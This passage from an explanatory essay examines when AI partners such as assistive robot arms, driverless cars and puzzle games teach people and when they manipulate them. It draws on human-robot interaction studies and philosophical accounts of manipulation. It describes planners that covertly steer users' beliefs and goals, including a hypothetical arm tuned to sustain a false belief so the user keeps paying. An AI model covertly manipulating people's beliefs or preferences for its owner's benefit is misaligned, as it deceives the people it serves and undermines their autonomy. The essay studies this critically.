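# Teaching and manipulation when an AI partner shapes how people learn

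## AI partners that change how people adapt

An AI partner is a robot or program that repeatedly acts with or alongside a person, so that each adapts to the other. Examples include an assistive robot arm and a driverless car that meets the same commuters every morning. The term also covers opponents in a game. Many of these systems contain a model of the person they deal with. Some also predict how that person will change with experience, and choose actions partly to bring about that change. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) notes a growing interest in robots that influence people, in both competition and cooperation.

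Steering means choosing behaviour because of the change it will cause in a person. The term is neutral, since piano teachers and confidence tricksters both steer people. The difficulty with AI partners is telling which of the two a given system resembles. Manipulation, which is what the trickster does, has no agreed definition, but it is roughly influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion and that is open to moral objection.

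### Mutual adaptation

When a person and a robot carry a table together, they have to settle which way to move it. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) describes three ways to do this. In robot adaptation, the robot works out what the person prefers and follows. In human adaptation, the robot keeps to its own plan until the person switches to that plan. In mutual adaptation, the robot estimates how willing the person is to change, and leads or follows accordingly.

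In the clearest example, a person uses a joystick to send an assistive arm towards the left of two bottles, while the robot's planner ranks the right one higher, perhaps because it is heavier and should go into the bin first. The arm begins by moving straight ahead, which commits it to neither bottle and tests how the person responds. If the person's inputs shift to match the arm, the software infers that they are adaptable and guides them to the bottle on the right. If they keep pushing left, they get the left bottle. The software uses a simple model in which people remember only the last few steps, infer the robot's plan from them, and switch to that plan with a probability that varies from person to person.

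In the experiment, teams with this arm performed better than teams whose arm always obeyed, and people trusted the two arms about equally. An arm that ignored its user and always went for the bottle it ranked higher scored best on the task, by definition, but people trusted it less. Nikolaidis (2017) acknowledges in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* that the guidance sometimes goes against the person's own preference.

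What changes inside the person over such rounds is their internal model: whatever they currently believe or want that guides their actions, such as an estimate of how heavy the arm feels. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, write the internal model as a list of numbers, θ, and treat learning as a rule that updates it:

$$\theta^{t+1} = f(\theta^{0},\; x^{0:t+1},\; u^{0:t})$$

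Here θ⁰ is the model the person starts with, x is everything that has happened in the world so far, and u is everything the person has done. The rule has no separate term for the robot's actions because x already includes the robot's movements. If someone pushes a joystick expecting a robot arm to respond at once and sees it lag, they get evidence about the arm's inertia. If the software had moved the arm differently, the person would have seen different evidence, and their next estimate would have been different too. Tian and colleagues let θ represent a preference or a goal as well as a belief about physics.

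Kumar, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, observe that researchers sometimes use "co-learning" and "co-adaptation" interchangeably, and that the prefix "co-" can mean either "collaborative" or "mutual". Adaptation on its own means a lasting change in a person's beliefs, skills, habits or goals that comes from repeated interaction.

### Reactions and lasting changes

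A driver who brakes because a car has just cut in is reacting. If the driver has met that car regularly for a month and now leaves room before it moves, the driver has adapted. The two can look the same in a single encounter. Tian and colleagues point out that a model treating the encounter as a game may predict the braking well even though the driver has learned nothing.

*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) describes a lane-merging controller that models the human driver with one fast-changing variable and one slow-changing variable. The fast variable is the driver's strategy, meaning how much the driver cares at that moment about getting ahead compared with avoiding a crash. The slow variable is the driver's belief about the robot car, which runs from 0 (it is assertive) to 1 (it will give way). The belief shapes the strategy, so a driver who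 expects the car to give way drives aggressively near it. But the belief shows only through the strategy, so the software cannot simply infer it from one manoeuvre.

People's immediate reaction to an AI partner can be the opposite of how they adapt to it over time. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, put people on simulated roads with a car whose planner was rewarded for slowing them down. The planner treated each encounter as a new game, so it did not account for people adapting. Forty-five people took part online and ten at a steering wheel, with 36 encounters each, spread over highways, intersections and roundabouts. At first the car slowed them, as the planner had predicted. By the last encounter, online participants chose to pass it more often and the drivers at the wheel made more progress along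 the road. Online choices at the roundabout did not change measurably, but people had rarely yielded there to begin with. Improved driving skill is unlikely to explain the changes, because participants had practised beforehand until they reached expert scores.

An AI partner can steer a person's behaviour many times without the person necessarily adapting at all. In *RILI*, Parekh, Habibian and Losey (2022) had a robot push coloured blocks across a table to people who then built towers. One person might always put the nearest block at the bottom, while another always put it at the top. The robot's software inferred each person's rule from earlier rounds and ordered the blocks so that the person would build the target tower. It succeeded in fewer than 35 rounds. The towers changed, but people may have followed the same rules throughout.

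A practical test is whether the change lasts after the behaviour that caused it has stopped. *Interaction-Shaping Robotics* (Gillet, Vázquez and colleagues, 2024) counts a robot's influence as long-lasting if it does, for instance if it persists the following day. The paper focuses on effects between people, which can appear early. In one game it describes, a robot admitted to feeling discouraged, and its human teammates later became more likely to explain their own mistakes to one another.

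Most of the ethical worry also concerns lasting change. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) places the greatest risk of manipulation in long-term interaction, because small influences accumulate there. The software's planning horizon matters for the same reason. A system that optimises one step ahead can startle someone or get them to click, but forming a habit takes many steps.

### Influence that happens and influence that someone plans

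Riley Rojas, a driver in Austin, has noticed that Waymo's driverless taxis stop for her, so she goes first at stop signs even when it is not her turn. Her account, in InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos*, is a single anecdote that began as a TikTok video. But it illustrates adaptation that nobody seems to have intended, since the cars are cautious for the sake of safety.

An AI partner steers how people adapt only if someone, or some planning algorithm, chose its behaviour for that effect. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reports that Waymo has been trying to make its vehicles "confidently assertive", and that they will now go round a stopped delivery truck even if that means crossing the double line. Other drivers may well revise their opinion of Waymos as a result, but if the car does this only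 to get past the truck, their change of opinion is a side effect.

Researchers differ on what makes an AI system's influence purposeful. Sagheb and colleagues reserve the word "influence" for purposeful change, which they define as occurring when the robot's new behaviour earns more reward than its old behaviour did and the person acts differently in response. A car that became more assertive for an unrelated reason, and happened to benefit when other drivers grew more cautious, would meet both conditions without any plan. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) supply the missing criterion, intent. They say a system has intent when it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, and that this implies nothing about whether it has a mind. For them, one sign of intent is that the system adjusts its behaviour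 in ways that maintain or increase its influence on the person.

Steering is easier to detect when the software's planner contains an explicit model of human learning. One can remove that model and check whether the planner still picks the same action. If the action changes, the software was steering the person, and its target was the internal model that the original action was chosen to produce in them.

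### Three running cases

A woman controls her new assistive robot arm with a joystick. The arm is heavier than it looks, so it lags when she pushes the joystick, and when she pushes harder it overshoots the cup she is reaching for. The software could correct every command so that the cup always arrives upright. Instead, it alters her commands to make the arm's weight easier to feel, though some of these changes don't help her move the cup. After a number of sessions, she has an accurate sense of how the arm moves and can work it with the assistance switched off. She knew all along that the software was helping her move things, but nobody told her it was also shaping what she learned.

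A driverless car has to change lanes on a busy road among commuters who pass it every day. If it waits for a gap, it may wait a long time, and the commuters will learn that it always waits. So the software moves the car's nose over the line early and holds it there, and the driver behind brakes. Over some weeks, the commuters come to expect the car to move in and start leaving space for it. This saves the car's passenger a little time but slightly delays the commuters.

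In the third case, a man playing a free puzzle game on his phone has lost the same level six times. The game's software estimates that players with a record like his tend to quit, so it makes the next board easier without telling him. He wins, feels that he has finally figured it out, and keeps playing, which earns the company money from advertisements and sometimes from a purchase. Designers call this dynamic difficulty adjustment, which means that a game automatically changes its difficulty in response to how the player performs.

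Systems like these have already been tried with real people and equipment. Tian and colleagues tested a version of the arm with real operators, and Mun and colleagues tried their merging controller on a full-size vehicle. In *Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games*, Ascarza, Netzer and Runge (2025) tracked more than 300,000 players of a commercial puzzle game whose software gave easier puzzles to players it classified as likely to leave.

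### Four criteria

Four considerations bear on whether steering of this kind is teaching or manipulation.

1. Interests: the case for calling it teaching is stronger when the change serves the person who changes, and weaker when it serves the partner's owner or someone else at that person's expense.
2. Disclosure and consent: it is stronger when the person knows that the partner is trying to change them and has agreed to it.
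3. Reasoning: it is stronger when the influence gives the person something to weigh, such as evidence, and weaker when it changes what they do without engaging their capacity to weigh reasons.
4. Reversibility: it is stronger when the person can easily resist the change, undo it later or leave the interaction.

An AI partner can meet one criterion and fail another. The robot arm does well on interests but poorly on disclosure. The car puts its nose over the line in plain view, but the driver who sees it never agreed to anything.

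### The argument from unavoidable influence

One might object that this inquiry is mistaken because an AI partner cannot avoid changing people. If people update their internal models from what they observe, including the AI's behaviour, then everything it does teaches them something. Drivers learn to push in front of a car that always gives way and to hold back from one that always insists. Unpredictable behaviour also teaches people something. Mun and colleagues cite findings that people exploit a predictable robot but grow cautious around one they cannot read, and some earlier controllers were deliberately erratic for this reason. Since the designer has to choose some lesson, it seems unreasonable to complain when they choose one knowingly.

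Defenders of nudges argue in the same way. A nudge changes how a choice is presented and so shifts behaviour, without removing options or making any of them much harder or more expensive to choose. A surgeon has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first, and a cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level, so defenders see no reason to object if the surgeon and the manager make these choices with the effect in mind.

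The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) argues that although people are always subject to some unintended non-rational influence, this does not license anyone to use such influence on them deliberately. It gives the example of Jones, who is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into other passengers. One of them is a rival for the same job, and Jones uses the crowding to bump him out of the door just as it closes, making him late. Some bumping was inevitable, but that does not excuse Jones for bumping his rival off the train.

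The reply shows that influence isn't permissible just because it is unavoidable. It does not show that deliberate influence is worse than accidental influence. Suppose Jones had used the crush to shove his rival clear of a closing door. That shove would have been just as deliberate, and the rival would probably have thanked him. The original shove was wrong because of whose interests it served and how little say the rival had in it, and deliberate influences can differ in both respects.

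Nobody can reasonably demand a partner that leaves people as it found them. Carroll and colleagues argue that a person's initial state is a poor baseline for measuring harm, since people change without anyone manipulating them, and many of the changes are good. For recommender systems, researchers have tried to estimate how someone's preferences would have changed with no recommender at all. That is harder to do for a car, which has to drive in some way if it is on the road. A more usable comparison is with a partner that does the same task but whose software doesn't account for what people will learn from it: an arm that only corrects commands, a car that merges based only on the gap in front of it, or a game whose levels stay equally hard. The steering should be judged on the difference between what people learn from that partner and what they learn from one that steers them.

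A designer who did not plan an effect can still become responsible for it. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for the safety of systems whose behaviour they did not foresee, and some side effects are easy to foresee. Once a company knows that its cautious cars teach drivers like Rojas to jump the queue, leaving the cars unchanged is also a decision about what drivers will learn.

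## Definitions of teaching, persuasion and manipulation

### Teaching

Riley Rojas learned from Waymo's taxis that she could go first at stop signs, but few people would say the taxis taught her. Teaching involves trying to bring about learning, though the attempt does not have to succeed. Fisher and Tallant (2023), in *Teaching and knowledge*, describe a swimming teacher, Sally, who demonstrates the strokes every week and holds her pupil Bob up in the water, yet Bob only splashes and sinks. They conclude that Sally was still teaching.

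Propagandists also try to get people to learn things, so trying to bring about learning isn't enough to count as teaching. The American philosopher Israel Scheffler added that a teacher must respect the pupil's capacity for independent judgement, which means offering reasons and accepting the pupil's right to ask for better ones. Bennett (1976), in *Teaching as Communication*, quotes his remark that "the giving of honest reasons" sets teaching apart from the deliberate modification of behaviour. A teacher who gives reasons risks having the pupil examine them and reject the conclusion.

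Conditioning avoids that risk by attaching a reward or a penalty to a behaviour until it becomes a habit, whether or not the person sees any point in it. Indoctrination looks more like teaching because it may use lectures and arguments, but it aims to produce a belief that the pupil will never seriously question. *The concept of indoctrination* reports the philosopher McClellan's description of it as counterfeit teaching, which the paper explains as sharing the properties of real teaching except for one that spoils the rest. Training is harder to classify, because a swimming coach can explain why a stroke works or simply drill it, and only the explaining clearly meets Scheffler's condition.

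Kilbourn (1982), in *Thoughts On Conceptual Analyses of Teaching*, compares two ways of detecting indoctrination. Paul Hirst looks at whether learners end up holding a belief rationally, which indicates instruction, or unshakably, which indicates indoctrination. Paul Komisar objects that we can tell whether someone is teaching without waiting for the outcome. In his view, a teacher performing an intellectual act of teaching shows the pupil both what they are trying to get across and the grounds for it.

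The assistive robot arm could pass Hirst's test while failing Komisar's. If a technician fits a lighter gripper and the woman's sense of the arm adjusts after a few pushes of the joystick, her estimate of its weight is open to correction, as Hirst requires. But the software never showed her that it was trying to teach her anything, so it fails Komisar's test. Hirst's test also has a drawback for designers, who can apply it only after the person has changed.

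Scheffler's condition may be too strict for skills. Bennett notes that other philosophers of education, such as B. Othanel Smith, agree that teaching is intentional and aims at learning but don't fully accept his restrictions on manner. Those restrictions rest on the view that education is centrally about fostering reason. That view has a long history and many current defenders, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Education* describes it as controversial. A robot arm can't state reasons, and neither can a parent's hand guiding a child's spoon, but both can supply evidence. The woman can check the arm's weight every time she pushes the joystick. A looser reading that accepts evidence in place of stated reasons still leaves the learner to judge whether to accept the lesson, which is the part of Scheffler's definition that matters most for AI partners.

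The lesson doesn't have to be strictly true, either. Fisher and Tallant point out that chemistry teachers often start with an atom whose electrons circle the nucleus like planets. The teachers know this model is false, but they are still teaching. Software that exaggerated an arm's weight for a few sessions to make the user notice it could also be teaching.

A tutor can also teach by staging an event. Inon (2022), in *Benign Manipulation in Education*, retells an episode from Rousseau's *Emile* in which a boy doubts that astronomy is useful. The next morning his tutor takes him for a walk and pretends that they are lost in a forest, when they are actually at the gate of Montmorency and a small copse hides it from the boy. Hot, hungry and in tears, the boy learns why it is useful to be able to find his way. His difficulty is real and he can judge for himself what would solve it, but the tutor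 has deceived him. Inon counts the episode as manipulation within education. If that is right, an AI partner that teaches someone may also be manipulating them.

### The main accounts of manipulation

Rational persuasion means giving people reasons and letting them weigh those reasons. Coercion means making the consequences of refusing so bad that nobody could reasonably expect a person to refuse. Much of the influence between the two is innocent, such as dressing up for a job interview. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation reviews competing accounts of which of these influences are manipulative.

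One definition of manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's reasoning altogether. The clearest example is subliminal advertising as people commonly imagine it, in which a message too brief to notice makes viewers buy a Coke. This definition leaves out many ordinary tactics, such as guilt trips, which usually give the victim plenty to think about. Widening it to cover every non-rational influence makes it too broad, because it would then include graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body, which aren't manipulative even when they tell smokers nothing new.

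Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum instead defined manipulation in 2019 as hidden influence, meaning that the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes their definition. It fits the surgeon who picks the survival rate because patients then tend to agree to the operation. It doesn't fit nagging or guilt trips, which are hard for the victim to miss. Some philosophers reply that the manipulator hides the intention, but a teenager who nags for a new phone is open about wanting it.

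Robert Noggle's 1996 account describes manipulation as a kind of trickery in which one person tries to make another's beliefs or emotions fall short of an ideal. A belief falls short by being false, and an emotion by not suiting the situation. Anne Barnhill adds that the result is typically not in the manipulated person's interest. Shakespeare's Iago is a clear example, since he gives Othello false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions. Peer pressure is harder to explain on this account, because teenagers who urge a friend to smoke need not deceive him about anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that supporters also disagree about whether the state of mind must actually be faulty or only be faulty by the influencer's standards. The first, objective standard is easier to apply to an AI partner, because it is unclear whether software has standards of its own.

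A doctor who lets a patient know that she will be upset if he refuses a drug makes refusing awkward without forcing him to take it. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King use this case to argue that manipulation includes pressure too weak to be coercion. A definition based on pressure covers nagging and emotional blackmail, but not a trick that the victim never notices. A definition could include both trickery and pressure, but then it is unclear what the two have in common.

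Noggle argued in 2025 that trickery and pressure both induce mistakes. Someone who falls for a trick acquires a faulty belief or emotion. Giving in to pressure means acting against one's own better judgement, like a parent who buys an ice cream knowing he shouldn't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it remains to be seen whether this claim about pressure will convince people. A tired parent may reasonably decide that ten minutes of peace is worth the price of an ice cream, in which case giving in isn't a mistake.

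Massimo Renzo (2025) thinks that manipulators use people's reasoning rather than bypass it. A manipulator interferes with people's efforts to respond to their own reasons, so that they do the wrong thing, or do the right thing for the wrong reason. (Moti Gorin, who holds a related view, argues that someone can manipulate people even by giving them good reasons.) Othello fits this account too, because he reasons his own way from a planted handkerchief to a false conclusion. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such accounts have to specify which reasons they mean, since the prudent choice and the moral one can differ.

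*Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) borrows a case from Joel Rudinow that is harder for Renzo to explain. A psychiatric clinic refuses to admit a man named Smith, so he climbs a water tower, and the police who talk him down bring him back for observation. Smith has fooled the police. The admitting officer knows what he is doing but now has little choice except to let him in. She seems to have responded correctly to her reasons, but he manipulated her by changing her situation. The driverless car does something similar when its front crosses the line, because its software creates an excellent reason for the driver behind to brake.

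Shlomo Cohen, in a 2025 book, doubts that any definition will cover all of this. He thinks manipulation is a cluster concept without sharp borders, so an influence is more or less manipulative depending on how closely it resembles clear cases. The metaphor of operating a person like a mechanism unifies the cluster. Features that make an influence more manipulative include getting into someone's head, exploiting their vulnerabilities and not being transparent. This would explain why every definition runs into counterexamples. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cohen also counts as manipulation the small tactics that ease someone's insecurities in social settings, and he concludes that manipulation isn't even typically bad. On his account, learning that a system is manipulative doesn't tell you whether to object to it.

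### Manipulation without intent

In *Online manipulation*, Jongepier and Klenk (2022) say that most philosophers think manipulation requires intention. To explain why, they use Marcia Baron's example of someone who apologises for manipulating a friend by saying that they didn't mean to and didn't realise they were doing it, which sounds odd. If most philosophers are right about this and software has no intentions, the puzzle game is only an instrument, and only the people who made or run it could be manipulators.

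However, the intention required for manipulation may be fairly minimal. Baron requires only that manipulators aim to get someone to do something and are reckless about how they do it. Kate Manne goes further with the example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents seem to be an attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, though Joan never consciously intends that.

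Learning systems make the question of intent more pressing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries different notifications and layouts and keeps those that increase purchases or time on a platform. It could settle on tactics we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. One could respond by dropping the requirement of intent, by saying that such systems only do something similar to manipulation, or by attributing the manipulation to designers who took too little care to prevent it.

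Michael Klenk's account of manipulation suits these systems better than most accounts do. He thinks manipulators use a method without regard to whether it reveals to the other person any reason to do, think or feel as the manipulator wants. An algorithm that selects notifications purely by their effect on sales fits that description whether or not it has a mind. The account may be too broad, since it also seems to cover people who dress well for interviews simply because it works. But designers can apply it by checking whether the system's method informs the person, as well as whether it succeeds.

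### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues describe four axes along which definitions of manipulation by AI systems can vary and ask how to measure each, but they don't settle on a definition.

A system has an incentive to change people if doing so increases its reward in training. Researchers can look for incentives by drawing a diagram of what affects what. If a path runs from the system's actions, through some feature of the person, to the reward, then the system has an incentive to control that feature. In the puzzle game, if the software learns from advertising revenue, the path runs from the difficulty of the next board, through the man's willingness to keep playing, to that revenue. A system may not act on an incentive, perhaps because it had too little training, and a system without one could do something manipulative by chance.

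Intent separates systems that reliably act on their incentives from those that don't. Under one test that Carroll and colleagues discuss, borrowed from criminal law, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. The robot arm's planner would meet all four conditions if it predicts how the woman will learn and its reward depends on what she learns. Foresight is harder to establish in language models and in many systems that learn by trial and error, because any model of the world they have is implicit and hard to inspect.

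Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Asking users about it is unreliable because they may misunderstand the system, and people tend to say yes when a researcher asks whether a system changed their behaviour. The paper considers judging harm by asking whether the person would have been better off, on balance, without the system's action.

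High scores for incentive and intent don't by themselves mean a system is doing something wrong, since a good piano teacher would score highly too. These two axes help establish whether a system is steering someone, while covertness and harm are more relevant to whether that person has grounds for complaint.

### The robot arm under each account

The accounts disagree about whether the arm manipulates the woman when it teaches her without her knowledge.

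| Account | Is the arm manipulating her? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reasoning | Unclear | She learns from evidence, but largely by feel |
| Hidden influence | Yes | She doesn't know that the software is shaping what she learns, and couldn't easily find out |
| Trickery | Probably not | Her final estimate is accurate |
| Pressure | No | Ignoring the lesson brings no penalty |
| Induced mistakes | Probably not | Any mistake is temporary and corrects itself |
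| Interference with reasons | No | Knowing how the arm moves helps her act on her reasons |
| Cluster concept | To some degree | The software works from a model of her mind and isn't transparent, but it exploits no weakness |
| Careless influence | No, if the planner chooses movements that show her how the arm behaves | The method gives her a reason to believe what she comes to believe |

Under the hidden-influence definition, the arm would no longer count as manipulative if the developers explained the teaching when she first set it up, even though it would move exactly as before. The verdict also depends on how the definition is worded. Carroll and colleagues quote a fuller version of the definition by Susser and his co-authors, which requires the manipulator to exploit a person's decision-making vulnerabilities. The arm doesn't obviously do that, even if she never learns about the teaching.

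The answer is only "probably not" because, when the arm overshoots the cup, she may think that her own push caused it, although the software added part of the movement. The software's designers could have foreseen this brief false belief. Anyone who counts every induced error as trickery will say that the arm tricked her, just as the tutor tricked Emile. Barnhill's version is more lenient, because the error serves the woman's interests.

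Now suppose the company wanted her to believe the arm was heavier than it is, so that she would keep paying for assistance. This arm would be manipulative under the trickery, mistake and reasons accounts. Under the hidden-influence account, both arms are manipulative, and nothing in the definition makes one worse than the other. Secrecy may be objectionable in both cases, but it can't be all that is wrong with the company's version.

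### What makes manipulation wrong

Jongepier and Klenk report Allen Wood's argument that if manipulation were wrong by definition, calling something manipulative would explain very little. Someone who asks what is wrong with social media and is told that it is manipulative learns something only if "manipulative" means more than "wrong". Manipulation also seems justified in some cases, such as when an interrogator tricks a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. In games, misdirection may not be wrong at all, so there is nothing wrong with a chess program setting a trap for its opponent. Baron's position allows for both kinds of case, because it holds that there is a presumption against manipulation which the context can cancel and other considerations can outweigh.

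The most obvious reason for that presumption is that manipulation can harm people. But people also object to manipulation that benefits them, as the argument over nudges shows, so harm can't be the only reason. Another common explanation is that manipulation undermines autonomy, a person's ability to run their own life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests this explanation with the case of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. A friend who manipulates her into staying away supports her own decision, but it would still have been better to find another way. Sarah Buss doubts the link with autonomy altogether. She argues that manipulators usually leave the choice to their victims, and that nobody would rationally reject all manipulation, because falling in love often involves a good deal of it. Defenders of the link can reply that a choice based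 on false information is less a person's own, since it is less likely to achieve what they want.

Others say that manipulators treat people as things. Claudia Mills writes that they see reasons as "causal levers", so they will use a bad reason as readily as a sound one if it works. Renzo thinks they take over a person's ability to reason and use it for their own ends, even when the end is the person's own good. The robot arm's software calculates which movement will produce which belief, but that alone doesn't seem to make it manipulative, since teachers also plan lessons around what pupils will conclude from them. On Mills's view, whether such planning is manipulative depends on whether the planner cares that the evidence is good or only that it works.

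Patricia Greenspan suggests that wrongful manipulation violates the terms of a particular relationship. A patient might accept corrections from a physiotherapist that commuters wouldn't accept from another car, so the same influence could be wrong in one setting and not in the other. Noggle takes the simpler view that inducing mistakes is bad because mistakes are bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether this captures the violation people often feel when they discover that someone has manipulated them.

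Sophie Gibert argues, more radically, that manipulation is never wrong as such, and that wrongful cases are wrong only because they infringe some other right. Her critics ask whether every wrongful case infringes a right, and whether there are independent grounds for believing in that right. The robot arm is a promising example for her. If the woman received it as part of her medical care, she may have had a right to know that it would try to change how she moves. Not telling her would then be wrong because it infringed that right, whichever definition of manipulation is correct. It is less clear which right the puzzle game infringes when it gives a man an easier board without telling him.

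Gibert's approach lets us judge an AI partner without first defining manipulation. Barnhill similarly recommends, for applied ethics in general, identifying the feature of the influence that prompted the complaint and asking whether influence of that sort is objectionable. For the arm, that feature is the lack of disclosure, which the developers could fix without giving up the lesson.

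## Why the same algorithm can teach or manipulate

An engineer could turn the honest robot arm into the company's deceptive one without rewriting its software. In both arms, the planner does the same calculation. It predicts how the woman will learn and chooses movements that bring her estimate of the arm's weight to a target. The engineer would only have to change that target from the arm's real weight to a higher figure that keeps her paying for assistance.

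### A planner that takes learning into account

Tian and colleagues built a planner that tracks the arm's position and the person's internal model together, because each movement changes both. If the planner can predict how the internal model will change, it can choose movements for what the person will learn from them, as a chess program chooses moves for the positions they lead to later.

To make the prediction, the software needs a model of how people learn. The researchers recorded 12 people learning to operate the arm without help and trained a neural network on the recordings. Nobody can observe a person's internal model directly, so the researchers inferred it from the person's commands, assuming that people give roughly the best command they can, given what they believe. Someone whose commands make no allowance for a lag, for example, presumably doesn't know about it. But if someone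 gives poor commands because they don't plan ahead, the network will wrongly infer a false belief about the arm, and the robot may then influence that person in ways nobody intended.

When the aim is to teach, the planner earns this reward at each step:

$$r = -\lVert \theta - \theta^{*} \rVert^{2} - \lVert \tilde{u} - u \rVert^{2}$$

Here θ is the person's current internal model, θ* is the target, u is the command the person gives, and ũ is the command the arm carries out. The planner loses reward for any gap between the internal model and the target, and for any change it makes to the person's commands. The best plan therefore closes the gap quickly while interfering as little as possible. The researchers set θ* to the arm's true dynamics, but the mathematics would work equally well with a false value.

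### The test with real operators

In a user study, ten people then steered a robot arm over a table by pointing a finger at a webcam. They had to reach four goals laid out in a diamond. The software gave the arm a consistent error in one direction, which participants had to discover and allow for. Each person made three runs of about a minute with teaching and three without, and the error was in a different direction for each set. During teaching, the arm carried out an even blend of the person's command and the planner's.

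At the start, the teaching arm exaggerated its own error, so people strayed further from the path than they would have otherwise, but they steered better afterward. Across the sessions, their commands were closer to optimal with teaching than without it (F(1, 19) = 12.943, p = 0.001). The researchers measured this while the teaching was running, so the result doesn't establish that the skill lasted. The participants were also all young adults with technical backgrounds.

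The participants didn't notice the benefit. Their ratings of how well they controlled the arm (p = 0.689) and how well they understood it (p = 0.299) did not differ measurably between the two conditions. Tian and colleagues suggest that the sessions may have been too short for people to feel a difference. Even so, designers can't rely on users to report that an arm has taught them something, and have little reason to expect users to be better at reporting that it has misled them.

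### When the robot has a preferred outcome

The same paper also describes two simulations in which the software changes what a person wants. In one, a simulated person steers an object towards one of three trays without noticing that only one has room. In the other, the person moves a robot arm straight towards a cup, although grasps are more likely to succeed from above. The researchers stipulate that the robot's choice is better than the person's in both cases.

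The reward here contains no term for the person's internal model. It penalises the planner for failing at the task in the robot's preferred way, for using effort and for overriding the person. The planner still steered the simulated people. Because it could predict that they would change their minds, it pushed hard early on until they adopted its goal, and then had less helping to do. A planner that treated people's goals as fixed pushed too weakly to change them and eventually just carried out their commands. The tower-building robot of Parekh and colleagues also has no explicit instruction to influence people, since its software maximises only the robot's own reward over repeated rounds.

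The simulated people never find out that the other trays are full. They revise their goal to one that would explain the movement they have just seen, so they come to want a tray because the arm keeps heading for it. They would come to want it in the same way if the robot's owner preferred that tray for some private reason. The study with real operators covered only the arm's physical behaviour, so it did not test whether real people would revise their goals this way.

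### A one-number example

Suppose the woman's internal model is a single number, her estimate of how heavy the arm feels. Each time she pushes the joystick, the estimate moves 30% of the way towards what she observes, o:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + 0.3\,(o_t - \theta_t)$$

Her estimate starts at 0.4, and the true value is 1.0. If the software leaves her command alone, she observes 1.0 and her estimate rises to 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.58. If the software exaggerates the lag so that the arm feels like 1.6, her estimate rises to 0.4 + 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.76. One exaggerated push therefore raises her estimate more than two unaltered ones, which would bring it to about 0.71. A second exaggerated push would bring it to 1.01, close to the true value, but a third would bring it to 1.19. The software has to stop before then, and the reward used by Tian and colleagues discourages further exaggeration because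 it would make her estimate less accurate and count as interference. This calculation does not settle whether the exaggeration deceives her.

Suppose the company sets the target at 1.5, a falsehood that is useful to it. The software can bring her estimate to 1.5 by the same means. But the first time she pushes the joystick without interference, she observes 1.0, and her estimate falls to 1.5 + 0.3 × (1.0 − 1.5) = 1.35. After five such pushes, it is about 1.08. To keep her at 1.5, the software has to go on making the arm feel like 1.5. If it leaves every other push alone, it has to make the pushes in between feel like 1.85.

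The software therefore has to keep interfering to maintain a false belief, but not a true one. The penalty for interference works against the company, because when the software doesn't interfere, she feels the arm as it really is. Suppose the planner measures interference by how far the felt weight departs from 1.0, and gives that penalty the same importance as the gap between her estimate and the target of 1.5. In the long run, it then does best by holding her estimate at 1.25, halfway between the truth and the target, and it loses reward at every step to keep her there. The company could get her estimate closer to 1.5 by making the penalty smaller.

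This suggests testing an AI partner by switching off its steering and seeing whether what the person learned survives as they continue the task. That is more informative than checking whether the software stops intervening by itself. In simulations of teaching, Tian and colleagues' planner usually stopped once the person's internal model was accurate enough. The exception was a simulated arm operator who ignored small discrepancies and so never quite reached the right answer. The planner kept intervening, even though it was steering the operator towards the truth. With the steering off, that operator's estimate would have stayed close to the truth, whereas the woman's false estimate of 1.5 would have started to fall.

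### Why the test fails for preferences

If θ is the tray that a person wants, no observation serves as the honest 1.0. A new preference may last because the person has found something worth wanting or because the influence was very effective, and a preference that fades was not necessarily false. Experience can correct the predictions behind a preference, as when someone tries a dish they expected to dislike and enjoys it. But the man who has come to want one more round of the puzzle game might have no mistaken belief that the next round could correct.

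When there is no true belief to teach, designers may choose what to teach because it is useful. Many AI systems learn what people want from their choices between two examples of behaviour, and the training assumes that people choose in a particular way. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested training people to fit this assumption. One group learned to judge behaviour by the reward it collected, and another by its regret, meaning how far it fell short of the best available decisions. Systems that learned from the regret group reached near-optimal performance more often than systems that learned from untrained people, while systems that learned from the reward group performed comparatively poorly. This is evidence that judging by regret is more useful to the system's designers, but not that it is a true belief to which ordinary experience would return people.

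### Machine teaching and data poisoning

Computer scientists know the same problem from cases in which the learner is a machine. In machine teaching, a teacher who already knows the answer designs training examples that will lead a learner to it. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, give the example of a learner that has to find a cut-off point somewhere between 0 and 1. To locate it to within 0.001, the learner needs on the order of 1,000 random examples, or about 10 if it can choose its own questions. A teacher needs only two, one just on each side of the cut-off. The general problem looks like this:

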